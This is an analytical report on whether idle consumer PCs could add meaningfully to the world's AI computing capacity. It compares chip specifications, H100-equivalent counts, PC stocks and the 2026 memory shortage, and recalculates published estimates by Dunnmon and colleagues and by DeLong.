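# Could consumer PCs add meaningfully to the world's AI compute?

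## What the question asks and how AI compute is measured

Most of the world's AI computation happens in data centres, on chips designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Personal computers can do the same arithmetic more slowly. Many have a graphics processing unit (GPU) bought for games, or a small neural processing unit (NPU) inside the main processor, and most of these chips are nearly idle for most of the day. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, an essay from a Stanford research group, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) urge the United States to treat such idle chips in its laptops and desktops as a strategic asset.

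An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that does this arithmetic quickly. GPUs, NPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are all accelerators. In this report, a PC is a desktop or laptop that a household owns or that one worker uses. Phones, games consoles and servers are not included.

The answer matters for forecasts because a leading public count of AI chips, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers flagship data-centre chips but not gaming GPUs. Projections that start from it therefore miss any usable capacity in homes and offices. The answer also matters to regulators, because export controls on chips and training-compute thresholds, like the one Epoch AI cites from the EU AI Act, are far easier to enforce on a few large data centres than on millions of households.

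### Capacity, useful output and added output

"Could PCs add meaningfully to the world's AI compute?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ a great deal.

One version of the question compares the raw capacity of PCs and data centres, measured as the combined peak speed of all the accelerators in each. This is the easiest version to answer because it requires only chip counts and specification sheets. But it overstates PCs' contribution, because it gives the peak speed of a laptop asleep in a bag the same weight as that of a chip that runs around the clock.

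Useful output is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many answers those machines could deliver, and how good they would be, given memory limits, electricity, switched-off machines and the quality of small models. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) roughly estimates that most of the world's computing capacity is now in personal devices, including phones, but that data centres and other intensively used systems do most of the real work. Personal devices run on batteries, idle or do trivial jobs, or sit behind security barriers that prevent anyone from pooling them. DeLong labels his numbers as guesses, but the distinction between capacity and useful work does not depend on them.

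Added output is what the world gains beyond what data centres would have supplied anyway. Suppose a laptop answers a question that its owner would otherwise have sent to an online chatbot. If the chatbot company had idle chips, the world ends up with the same number of answers as before. If the company's chips were all busy, the laptop frees capacity to answer somebody else's question. So added output depends on what limits data centres. Dunnmon and colleagues think the main limit in the United States is the difficulty of getting electricity to data-centre sites through slow grid connections. If they are right, PCs would add output, because laptops plug into wiring that already exists. The case is weaker if companies can build data centres nearly as fast as demand grows, and they are building fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter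 has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A PC scheme that took two years to organise would join a much larger stock of data centres than existed when it was planned.

### Training, inference and the size of a model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training a large model takes weeks on many tightly connected chips, while users want answers within seconds.

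Both activities use data-centre capacity, and inference does not always use more of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of the 2025 compute spending of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to research and training. PCs that could only run finished models would therefore replace only part of what data centres do, even if they ran those models well.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Inference has two phases, which strain hardware differently. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe both from the perspective of Google's data centres. In the first phase, "prefill", the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once. This resembles training, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, "decode",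 the model produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token, so decoding speed is limited by how fast the chip can read memory.

The amount of fetching and arithmetic depends on the model's size, which can be measured in total or active parameters. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The active parameters are the weights that a token uses. Dunnmon and colleagues compare a cloud model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, with a PC model, GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion in total and 3.6 billion active. The larger model needs about six times as much arithmetic per token. It needs nearly twelve times as much storage, because all the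 experts have to stay in memory, including those the next token doesn't use.

Storage also depends on how many bits each weight takes up. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes (GB) and one with 70 billion fills 140 GB, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same two models take up about 4 GB and 35 GB, plus a little overhead. The same review reports that GPTQ, a widely used method, can reduce weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

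A model stored in 4 bits does not automatically run at a chip's rated 4-bit speed. Methods like GPTQ compress the stored weights, but the chip may still calculate at higher precision. Compressing the intermediate values is considerably harder. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, some of these values are around a hundred times the typical size, and simple rounding to 8 bits then damages the results. Better methods exist, and 8-bit calculation is now common.

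### Three numbers that size a chip

Three specifications describe most of what matters about an accelerator. The first is how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second at a stated precision. Specification sheets give this in trillions, as TOPS for whole-number arithmetic and teraFLOPS for arithmetic with fractional values. The figure means little without the precision. For example, on the H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre GPU, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the storage and doubles the throughput, according to NVIDIA (2022).

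Memory size determines which models fit. Memory must hold both the model's weights and the "key-value cache", a store of intermediate results for every token of the conversation. The cache grows with the conversation. For Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, which is more than the 16-bit weights take up.

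Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second, usually decides how fast one user sees an answer appear. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip running a model without experts on short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ B and (2 × N × b) ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the operations per second and b the number of requests the chip serves at once. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter per token.

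NVIDIA's architecture document for the GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, gives a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second and a peak of 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second. When the card runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, reading the 8 GB of weights takes about 4.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so its calculating units are idle more than 99% of the time. Data centres recover much of this idle time by batching, which means serving many requests from a single reading of the weights. A PC with one user has little chance to do this.

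The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson point out that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Comparing PCs and data centres by operations per second alone therefore relies on the specification that least often limits a PC running a chatbot for its owner.

### The H100-equivalent

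Operations per second are still the usual measure, because chip designers publish them for nearly every chip and they are easy to add up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them to H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The peaks are "dense" figures, which assume that the chip multiplies every number in the matrix. Epoch AI describes the measure as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

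It also reasons that the choice of 8 bits seldom matters, since most chips speed up in the same proportion when the numbers get shorter. Gaming cards are an awkward exception. Here is the RTX 5090 against the H100, with arithmetic in trillions of dense operations per second:

| Specification | RTX 5090 | H100 | RTX 5090 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole-number arithmetic | 838 | 1,979 | 0.42 |
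| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16 format) | 209.5 | 989.5 | 0.21 |
| Memory size | 32 GB | 80 GB | 0.40 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 0.53 |

The card counts as 0.42 of an H100 at 8-bit precision and 0.21 at 16-bit. A million of these cards would therefore count as 420,000 or 210,000 H100e, depending on which precision is used for the comparison.

The difference comes from accumulation, the running total that matrix arithmetic keeps as it multiplies pairs of numbers. The total may need more bits than the numbers do. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at half speed when the total has 32 bits, as it does in the BF16 row, but its H100 tables don't list separate speeds by the size of the total. The RTX 5090's 8-bit speed also drops, to 419 trillion operations per second, or 0.21 H100e, when the numbers are in FP8 format and the total has 32 bits. The 0.42 conversion is therefore generous to the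 RTX 5090.

The right conversion depends on the workload. 8-bit arithmetic is a fair default for inference, but the evidence for training is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models, found that 16-bit formats were still the norm, and projected that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028. However, the chip-sales database describes 8-bit formats as already widely used for training at major labs. H100e figures below use dense 8-bit operations unless otherwise stated.

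The RTX 5090 is also about the best gaming card available. The RTX 5070, a cheaper card of the same generation, provides 0.12 H100e and has 12 GB of memory. The older RTX 3070 provides 0.08 H100e and has 8 GB.

### Advertised TOPS

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises a different figure, 3,352 "AI TOPS", which is four times the dense 8-bit rate. Using 4-bit arithmetic doubles the rate, and sparsity doubles it again. Sparsity lets the chip skip work when two out of every four weights are zero, so only a model whose weights follow that pattern gets the second doubling.

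The gaming card's official figure of 3,352 trillion operations per second isn't directly comparable with the H100's official 1,979. The first counts 4-bit operations and assumes sparsity, while the second counts 8-bit operations without sparsity. Dividing one by the other makes the gaming card look about 70% faster than the data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's H100 page also lists a headline figure of 3,958, which assumes sparsity, according to a footnote in the datasheet. Using that figure removes the sparsity mismatch but still compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic. It puts the gaming card at 0.85 of an H100, double the value at equal precision, which is already generous.

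Comparisons between generations of PC hardware can mislead in the same way. The RTX 5090's headline figure is about two and a half times the best 8-bit figure for its predecessor, the RTX 4090, but it is measured in FP4, a 4-bit format that the RTX 4090 does not support. The improvement is 27% when both cards are compared at 8-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. A TOPS figure that doesn't state its precision or whether it assumes sparsity could be off by a factor of four, which is enough to make a modest contribution from PCs look large.

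### Ratio and share

Estimates are also easy to confuse because some writers give PC capacity as a percentage of data-centre capacity (a ratio), while others give it as a percentage of PCs and data centres together (a share). A ratio r corresponds to a share of r ÷ (1 + r). If PCs had 37.5 units of capacity for every 100 in data centres, the ratio would be 37.5%, but their share would be 37.5 ÷ 137.5, or about 27%. The difference hardly matters for small contributions (a ratio of 5% is a share of 4.8%), but it is substantial for large ones (a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%).

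## How many AI chips are in data centres and how many in PCs

Any estimate of the PC share compares the stock of chips in PCs with the stock in data centres, and the evidence is far better for data centres. Epoch AI keeps a quarterly database of data-centre chips, with error ranges and a public log of corrections. The evidence for PCs consists of shipment totals, a survey of gamers and a few round numbers from companies with a commercial interest.

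### How Epoch AI counts data-centre chips

Chip designers seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so most of the count is estimated from financial figures. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's reported revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price.

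The estimated number of chips depends as much on their price as on revenue. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor with more memory, the H200). That means 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China through October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is a little high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, but still good agreement for an estimate made without access to NVIDIA's sales records.

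Epoch uses different methods for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings and divides it by a price per chip calculated from manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch relies mainly on volumes Amazon has disclosed. The Huawei figures come from outside analysts and are not based on a revenue model.

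Epoch AI has made big corrections to its numbers for individual product lines. In March 2026 it cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Two months earlier it had raised the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, although the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, because it now thinks Google switched to faster models sooner. Neither correction moved the world total by much more than 5%, because a Trainium2 counts as only about two-thirds of an H100 and TPUs are about a fifth of the stock. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual entries mostly span a factor of two. The total is probably more certain than the individual entries, unless their errors are all in the same direction.

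### What the count leaves out

The database omits several smaller makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI thinks all the missing data-centre chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The database also doesn't subtract retired chips, and its records begin in 2022 or later, but this matters little because most of the stock is under two years old.

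Of the chips Epoch leaves out, gaming GPUs are the ones relevant to PCs. Epoch excludes consumer hardware partly because it is less suitable for large AI workloads, which is true and which later sections discuss. The other reason is that it brings in relatively little revenue. Data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of NVIDIA's recent revenue, and gaming, professional and automotive chips together make up the rest.

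The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a dollar buys far more peak arithmetic in a gaming card. Epoch prices NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell GPU that counts as about 2.5 H100e, at $33,000 to $42,000, or roughly $15,000 per H100e. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and counts as 0.42 H100e, or under $5,000 per H100e. Revenue therefore understates the arithmetic in gaming cards by a factor of about three at 8-bit precision, or about one and a half at 16-bit. Gaming cards also had a head start, since NVIDIA has sold them with matrix units since 2018. This doesn't make a gaming card a substitute for a GB200, but it does mean that we can't determine from the revenue split how much capacity is in homes.

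### The stock at the end of 2025 and in autumn 2026

By the end of 2025, designers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e, more than half of it in that year. Some of these chips may not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e are operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it happened "within weeks". But NVIDIA may record a sale when a server builder receives the chips, well before a data centre does, so it isn't clear that the one-quarter lag is right.

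Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, gives a more precise total of 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025, and assumes all of it was running by 31 March 2026. Only about 26% of that total, 5.2 million H100e, was in the large data centres that Epoch tracks individually through satellite images, permits and company statements.

Two extrapolations suggest that designers had sold about 40 million H100e in total by autumn 2026. The first starts from sales of about 4 million H100e a quarter in late 2025, as implied by the gap between the one-quarter and two-quarter figures. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, designers sold about 19 million more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 39 million. The second uses Epoch AI's November 2026 report that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that refers to the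 whole stock, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 grew to about 42 million a year later.

Broadcom's shipments are consistent with this. It delivered about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, double that of the previous quarter. The first method implies about 8 million H100e for the whole industry in those months, so Google's chips would make up about a quarter, which is a plausible share.

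| Date | Sold, million H100e | Operating, one-quarter lag | Operating, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| End of September 2026 (extrapolated) | about 40 | about 31 | about 25 |

The lag may well have grown in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts on an earnings call that the company "can ship significantly more" but worries about whether customers will deploy the chips on time. Tan linked the company's cautious forecast to the availability of data-centre sites as well as to supply constraints. If finished chips are waiting for buildings and power, the right-hand column is the better guide to what data centres can do today.

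### How fast the stock is growing

According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. In the latest year it grew 2.6-fold, a rate at which it doubles in just under nine months.

Much of the difference comes from 2023, when the first rush for H100s raised the capacity added each quarter about six-fold in a year. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not recognised any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. A figure near 2.6 also makes arithmetical sense, because when the additions to a stock grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the stock ends up growing at about the same rate.

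Whether this growth can last depends on spending. Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, while chips provide roughly 30% more computing per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that computing grows about 2.2-fold a year. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, so another few years at the same pace would require a very different economy.

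Comparisons between PCs and data centres need figures from the same date, because at 2.6-fold annual growth, about 60% of data-centre capacity is less than a year old. Dividing the PCs of late 2026 by the data-centre chips of late 2025 makes PCs look about twice as important as they are. PCs are replaced far more slowly, so unless they improve at a similar rate, their ratio to data centres falls every quarter, even if all of them stay in use.

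### Who owns the chips and what they do

Ownership of data-centre chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of that was in its own TPUs.

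The same analysis gives Chinese companies just over 5%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* later estimated, from customs records and Chinese production, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The first figure counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones, while the second counts them by the country where they arrived. Both put most of the world's AI chips in the United States and under very few owners.

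Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world total. Much of the rest runs services such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds, so these counts of "AI compute" cover much more than chatbots.

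### Memory bandwidth as a second measure

Memory bandwidth usually limits how quickly data-centre chips generate text. Epoch AI calculates the total by multiplying the number of chips shipped of each model by that model's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports Hopper-generation H100s and H200s together, although their memory differs, so Epoch AI estimates the H200's rising share by fitting a curve through points taken from press reports and supply-chain estimates.

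The total was about 70 million terabytes per second (TB/s) at the end of 2025 and had been growing 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The 90% range of 68 to 75 million TB/s is too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about which variants of each chip customers bought but leaves out most of the uncertainty about how many they bought.

The data-centre stock's 70 million TB/s of bandwidth equals that of about 21 million H100s, at 3.35 TB/s each. The stock is therefore about the same size in H100 equivalents whether measured by bandwidth or arithmetic. PCs have more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic than an H100 does. NVIDIA's RTX 4060, a common mid-range gaming card, has 6% of an H100's dense 8-bit arithmetic but 8% of its bandwidth. A recent laptop has about 2% of the arithmetic and nearly 4% of the bandwidth. An estimate of the PC share based on bandwidth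 will therefore be higher than one based on operations for the same number of machines.

### Counting PCs

Microsoft said in 2025 that Windows ran on more than 1.4 billion devices active each month. Sales figures suggest a similar total for PCs. IDC, a market-research firm, put worldwide PC shipments at about 260 million in 2024, which implies 1.3 to 1.6 billion PCs in use if each lasts five or six years. Both estimates include some machines that fall outside the definition of a PC used here, such as shared computers in schools and shops.

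The total number of PCs is a poor measure of their AI capacity, because most have almost none. Their capacity depends on how many belong to each of a few classes, and there is little evidence on this. The specifications below are typical values from manufacturers' data sheets. The machine counts are rough, and each could be wrong by a third or more.

| Class of PC | Machines in use (rough) | Dense 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations/s | Memory available to a model | Memory bandwidth |
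|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete gaming GPU with matrix units | 100–200 million | 100–250 | 8–12 GB on the card | 270–670 GB/s |
| Mac with Apple's own chips | 100–130 million | 11–38 (Neural Engine only) | 8–24 GB, shared | 70–150 GB/s |
| Windows laptop with an NPU | 70–150 million | 10–50 (NPU only) | 16–32 GB, shared | 90–135 GB/s |
| Older or basic machine with no AI accelerator | about 1–1.2 billion | around 1 | 4–16 GB, shared | 35–50 GB/s |

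Shared memory also has to hold the operating system and any other open programs, so a 16 GB laptop may have only 8 or 10 GB free for a model. A gaming card has less memory, but nearly all of it is available.

### Gaming cards

The lower end of the range for gaming cards comes from NVIDIA, which said in January 2024 that more than 100 million of its RTX GPUs were in use. NVIDIA sells its consumer cards with matrix units under the RTX brand. The figure is a round number from a marketing announcement and is nearly three years old, but it is the most direct one any manufacturer has published.

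Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 and more in 2025, with NVIDIA supplying more than four in five. These figures exclude laptops with built-in gaming GPUs. The stock is now above 100 million, but adding up every card sold since 2018 would overcount it, because many buyers are replacing an old card, which may be given away or left unused. About 150 million seems reasonable, although the evidence doesn't rule out 120 million or 200 million.

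The total compute in gaming PCs depends as much on which cards they have as on how many there are. The video-game store Steam surveys its users' hardware every month, and for years the most common cards have been mid-range models such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, which count as 0.05 and 0.06 H100e. The RTX 5090, which counts as 0.42 H100e, was in fewer than 1% of surveyed machines throughout 2025. Multiplying the number of gaming PCs by the speed of the best card would overstate their total compute about seven-fold.

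The survey is voluntary and reaches only Steam users, so it leaves out office workstations and cards bought for video editing. It also publishes percentages without machine counts. It is still the best public evidence on which cards people own, and any bias towards keen gamers would make the typical card look better than it is.

### Macs, NPU laptops and the rest

Apple stopped publishing Mac unit sales after 2018, when it said 100 million Macs were in active use. Analysts have since estimated shipments of roughly 20 to 30 million a year. Apple began moving Macs to its own chips in late 2020, so sales since then suggest somewhat more than 100 million Macs have those chips, nearly all recent enough to still be in use.

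The arithmetic speed of Macs is harder to state. Apple rates the Neural Engine, its version of an NPU, at 11 trillion operations per second in the M1 of 2020 and 38 trillion in the M4 of 2024, without always giving the precision. Popular programs for running language models on a Mac generally use the graphics part of the chip instead, so the table's arithmetic figure is too low for many Macs. A few expensive Macs are much more capable. The desktop M3 Ultra chip reads memory at 819 GB/s and launched with up to 512 GB of memory, far more than any gaming card has. These Macs are too rare to affect a world total, but they change which models an individual owner can run.

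The count of Windows laptops with NPUs is the least certain of the three. It comes mostly from analysts' figures for "AI PCs", a sales category that varies in definition and often includes Macs. Gartner, another market-research firm, forecast in August 2025 that AI PCs would make up 31% of that year's PC market, or about 78 million units. Excluding Macs leaves perhaps 50 million, plus a smaller number from 2024 and those sold so far in 2026.

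The "AI PC" category also mixes very different chips, so counting every AI PC as a serious AI machine would be a mistake. The first laptop NPUs performed 10 to 16 trillion operations per second, while Microsoft's "Copilot+" label requires at least 40 trillion and 16 GB of memory. Even a Copilot+ laptop equals only about 0.02 H100e, so it would take three to match the arithmetic of one RTX 4060.

PCs with no accelerator are by far the largest class but contribute the least. Each performs about a trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a billion of them perform fewer operations per second than 10 million mid-range gaming cards and barely affect the total. Each has roughly a sixth of a mid-range card's memory bandwidth and can run small models slowly.

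Adding the rows would count some machines twice, because a new gaming laptop often has both an NPU and a discrete GPU. This inflates the number of machines but has little effect on total computing power, since the GPU is far more powerful than the NPU. NVIDIA's installed base also leaves out gaming cards from AMD and Intel, which makes the count too low. Some RTX cards are in university clusters, internet cafés and rented servers, so they are consumer hardware but not PCs in the sense used here.

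Most of the uncertainty in PC capacity comes from the number and average speed of gaming cards. Better data on laptops would barely change the estimate.

### The 2026 memory shortage

Data centres and PCs also compete for parts, and in 2026 the scarce part is memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, while PCs use cheaper kinds. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM and most of its ordinary memory, and each silicon wafer they use for HBM is unavailable for ordinary memory. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

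AI chips consumed more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and demand exceeded supply by so much that prices spiked in early 2026. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for the logic dies that do the arithmetic stayed at 13% to 14%. A company that sells AI chips for tens of thousands of dollars each can pay much more for memory than one that sells $600 laptops.

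Memory makers have shifted towards more profitable customers. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. In the same month, IDC warned that PC sales could fall by as much as 9% in 2026 in its most pessimistic scenario, while PC prices rise.

The effect on the number of PCs is small. A 9% drop in a year's sales is about 25 million machines, less than 2% of the PCs in use, and owners who put off a purchase keep using their old machine. The effect on useful AI capacity is likely to be larger, because the missing sales would have been new machines with accelerators, and because the obvious way to hold down a laptop's price is to put less memory in it. Cutting a laptop's memory from a planned 16 GB to 8 GB doesn't change its rated operations per second, but a model that needs 12 GB no longer fits.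 Gaming cards are affected too, because they also need fast memory from these three suppliers.

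## Estimates of the PC share of AI compute

Published estimates of how much computing idle personal hardware could add range from about a third more AI capacity in the United States to twenty times as much useful computing worldwide. They cover different machines and use different units, and none compares the world's PCs with its AI data centres. The best-documented estimate is by Dunnmon and colleagues, whose footnotes give enough detail to recalculate the figure.

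### The 30–40% estimate for the United States

Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that American PCs could add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity. They start from about 133 million US households, of which 86–87% own a desktop or laptop. Adding second machines and PCs in workplaces and schools brings their total to 200–220 million. They estimate that about a third of these contain an AI accelerator: 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20–25 million PCs with NVIDIA RTX GPUs, and 10–15 million other PCs with an NPU. These add up to 70–80 million, and they use the lower figure.

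They then assume that each PC averages 150 TOPS at 8-bit precision, and that US data centres hold 14 million accelerators at about 2,000 TOPS each:

PCs: 70 million × 150 TOPS = 10.5 billion TOPS

Data centres: 14 million × 2,000 TOPS = 28 billion TOPS

Ratio: 10.5 ÷ 28 = 37.5%

The data-centre side of the estimate treats every accelerator as an H100. This introduces little error, even though fewer than a quarter of the AI chips sold by October 2025 were H100s or H200s, because the slower and faster chips roughly balance out. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists sales by model. The slower chips include 2.4 million of Google's TPU v5e, worth 0.2 H100e each, and 1.5 million of the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, worth 0.15. The faster ones include about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs, worth 2.5 H100e each. The whole list adds up to roughly 20.7 million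 chips and 18.1 million H100e, or 0.9 H100e per chip, and Epoch AI's later corrections to its Amazon and Google figures bring the average closer to one.

The total of 14 million also agrees with Epoch AI's estimates of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and a US share of 72%, which give 14.4 million. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, so the running capacity was smaller and PC capacity was somewhat larger relative to it.

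The evidence for the PC side of the estimate is much weaker. Dunnmon and colleagues give no source for the average of 150 TOPS, and it is hard to reconcile with their mix of machines. Macs make up 40 million of the 70 million PCs, and Apple rates the Neural Engines in Macs at 11 to 38 TOPS. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives up to 27 teraFLOPS for a laptop with Apple's M3 Pro chip. DeLong gives about 100 TOPS even for a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max, one of the fastest chips Apple makes.

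If a typical Mac delivers 25 TOPS and a typical NPU laptop 30, the 20 million RTX machines would have to average 460 TOPS to bring the overall average up to 150. That is nearly four times the speed of an RTX 4060 and more than half that of an RTX 5090. Even if every Mac delivered the 100 TOPS of DeLong's machine, the RTX machines would still have to average 310.

If the RTX machines instead average 120 TOPS, about the speed of an RTX 4060, the average for all 70 million PCs is 53 TOPS and the ratio drops from 37.5% to 13%. That may be too low, because the count of RTX machines is based on NVIDIA's old figure of 100 million worldwide. If the world total is nearer 150 million and a quarter of them are in the US, the US ratio is about 20%. The published figure is therefore probably too high by a factor of two or three.

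Dunnmon and colleagues also describe the 150 TOPS as "effective" throughput, meaning what a PC achieves in practice, whereas the 2,000 TOPS for data-centre chips is a peak figure. A PC that achieved 150 TOPS in practice would need an even higher peak, so treating 150 as effective throughput widens the gap.

### From the United States to the world

The estimate covers only the United States, which has roughly 72% of the world's data-centre AI capacity but about a quarter of its PCs. Worldwide, PC capacity would be about four times larger and data-centre capacity only 1.4 times larger, so the ratio of PC to data-centre capacity should be nearly three times the American one.

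Applied worldwide, the Stanford method implies that the world's PCs matched its AI data centres in computing power. About 100 million RTX machines, 100 million Macs and perhaps 80 million other AI PCs, at 150 TOPS each, come to 42 billion TOPS, compared with about 40 billion for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Quoting 30–40% as a global figure therefore understates what Dunnmon and colleagues' inputs imply. The inflated average speed raises their estimate, while the restriction to the United States lowers it.

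### Estimates that include phones and other devices

DeLong's estimate covers far more hardware, including phones, tablets, watches and connected appliances as well as PCs, and it counts every kind of computing work. DeLong guesses that all this hardware can perform 10 billion TOPS, that data centres and other intensively used systems account for 0.4 billion of that, and that about 0.5 billion is in use at any moment. Dividing 10 by 0.5 gives the claim that fully using every idle device would multiply useful computation twentyfold, though DeLong says nobody could do this.

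DeLong's guess of 0.4 billion TOPS for data centres is too low by a factor of about a hundred. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 total 40 billion TOPS, four times DeLong's figure for every computer on Earth. The data-centre guess equals about 200,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that one site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million.

Old data may explain the error. DeLong quotes a 2023 count of supercomputers and public clouds, which gives 25 to 30 exaFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about 30 times faster at 8 bits than at 64, so at that ratio the same machines would reach roughly 0.8 billion TOPS, not far from DeLong's guess for data centres. But most of today's AI chips didn't exist in 2023. If Epoch AI's figure replaces that guess, and all of DeLong's remaining 9.6 billion TOPS belongs to personal devices, running those devices at full capacity would add about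 24% to the peak capacity of AI data centres.

The essay also contains an arithmetic error. DeLong calculates that one 100-TOPS machine, running day and night, would do 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the world's computing work, and concludes that 500 such machines could do 1% of it. But 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ is 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. By DeLong's figures, reaching 1% would take 50,000 machines. Matching 1% of the peak capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 4 million.

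*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge* also claims that devices outside data centres together offer computing power "comparable to the cloud", because there are billions of them and they sit idle for an average of eight hours a day. The paper gives 5 to 7 teraFLOPS for a phone. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, a little over three billion phones would match the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, provided they all ran at peak speed around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take ten billion phones, more than one for every person in the world. The claim is therefore reasonable for peak capacity, but not for the capacity available during the idle hours the paper gives.

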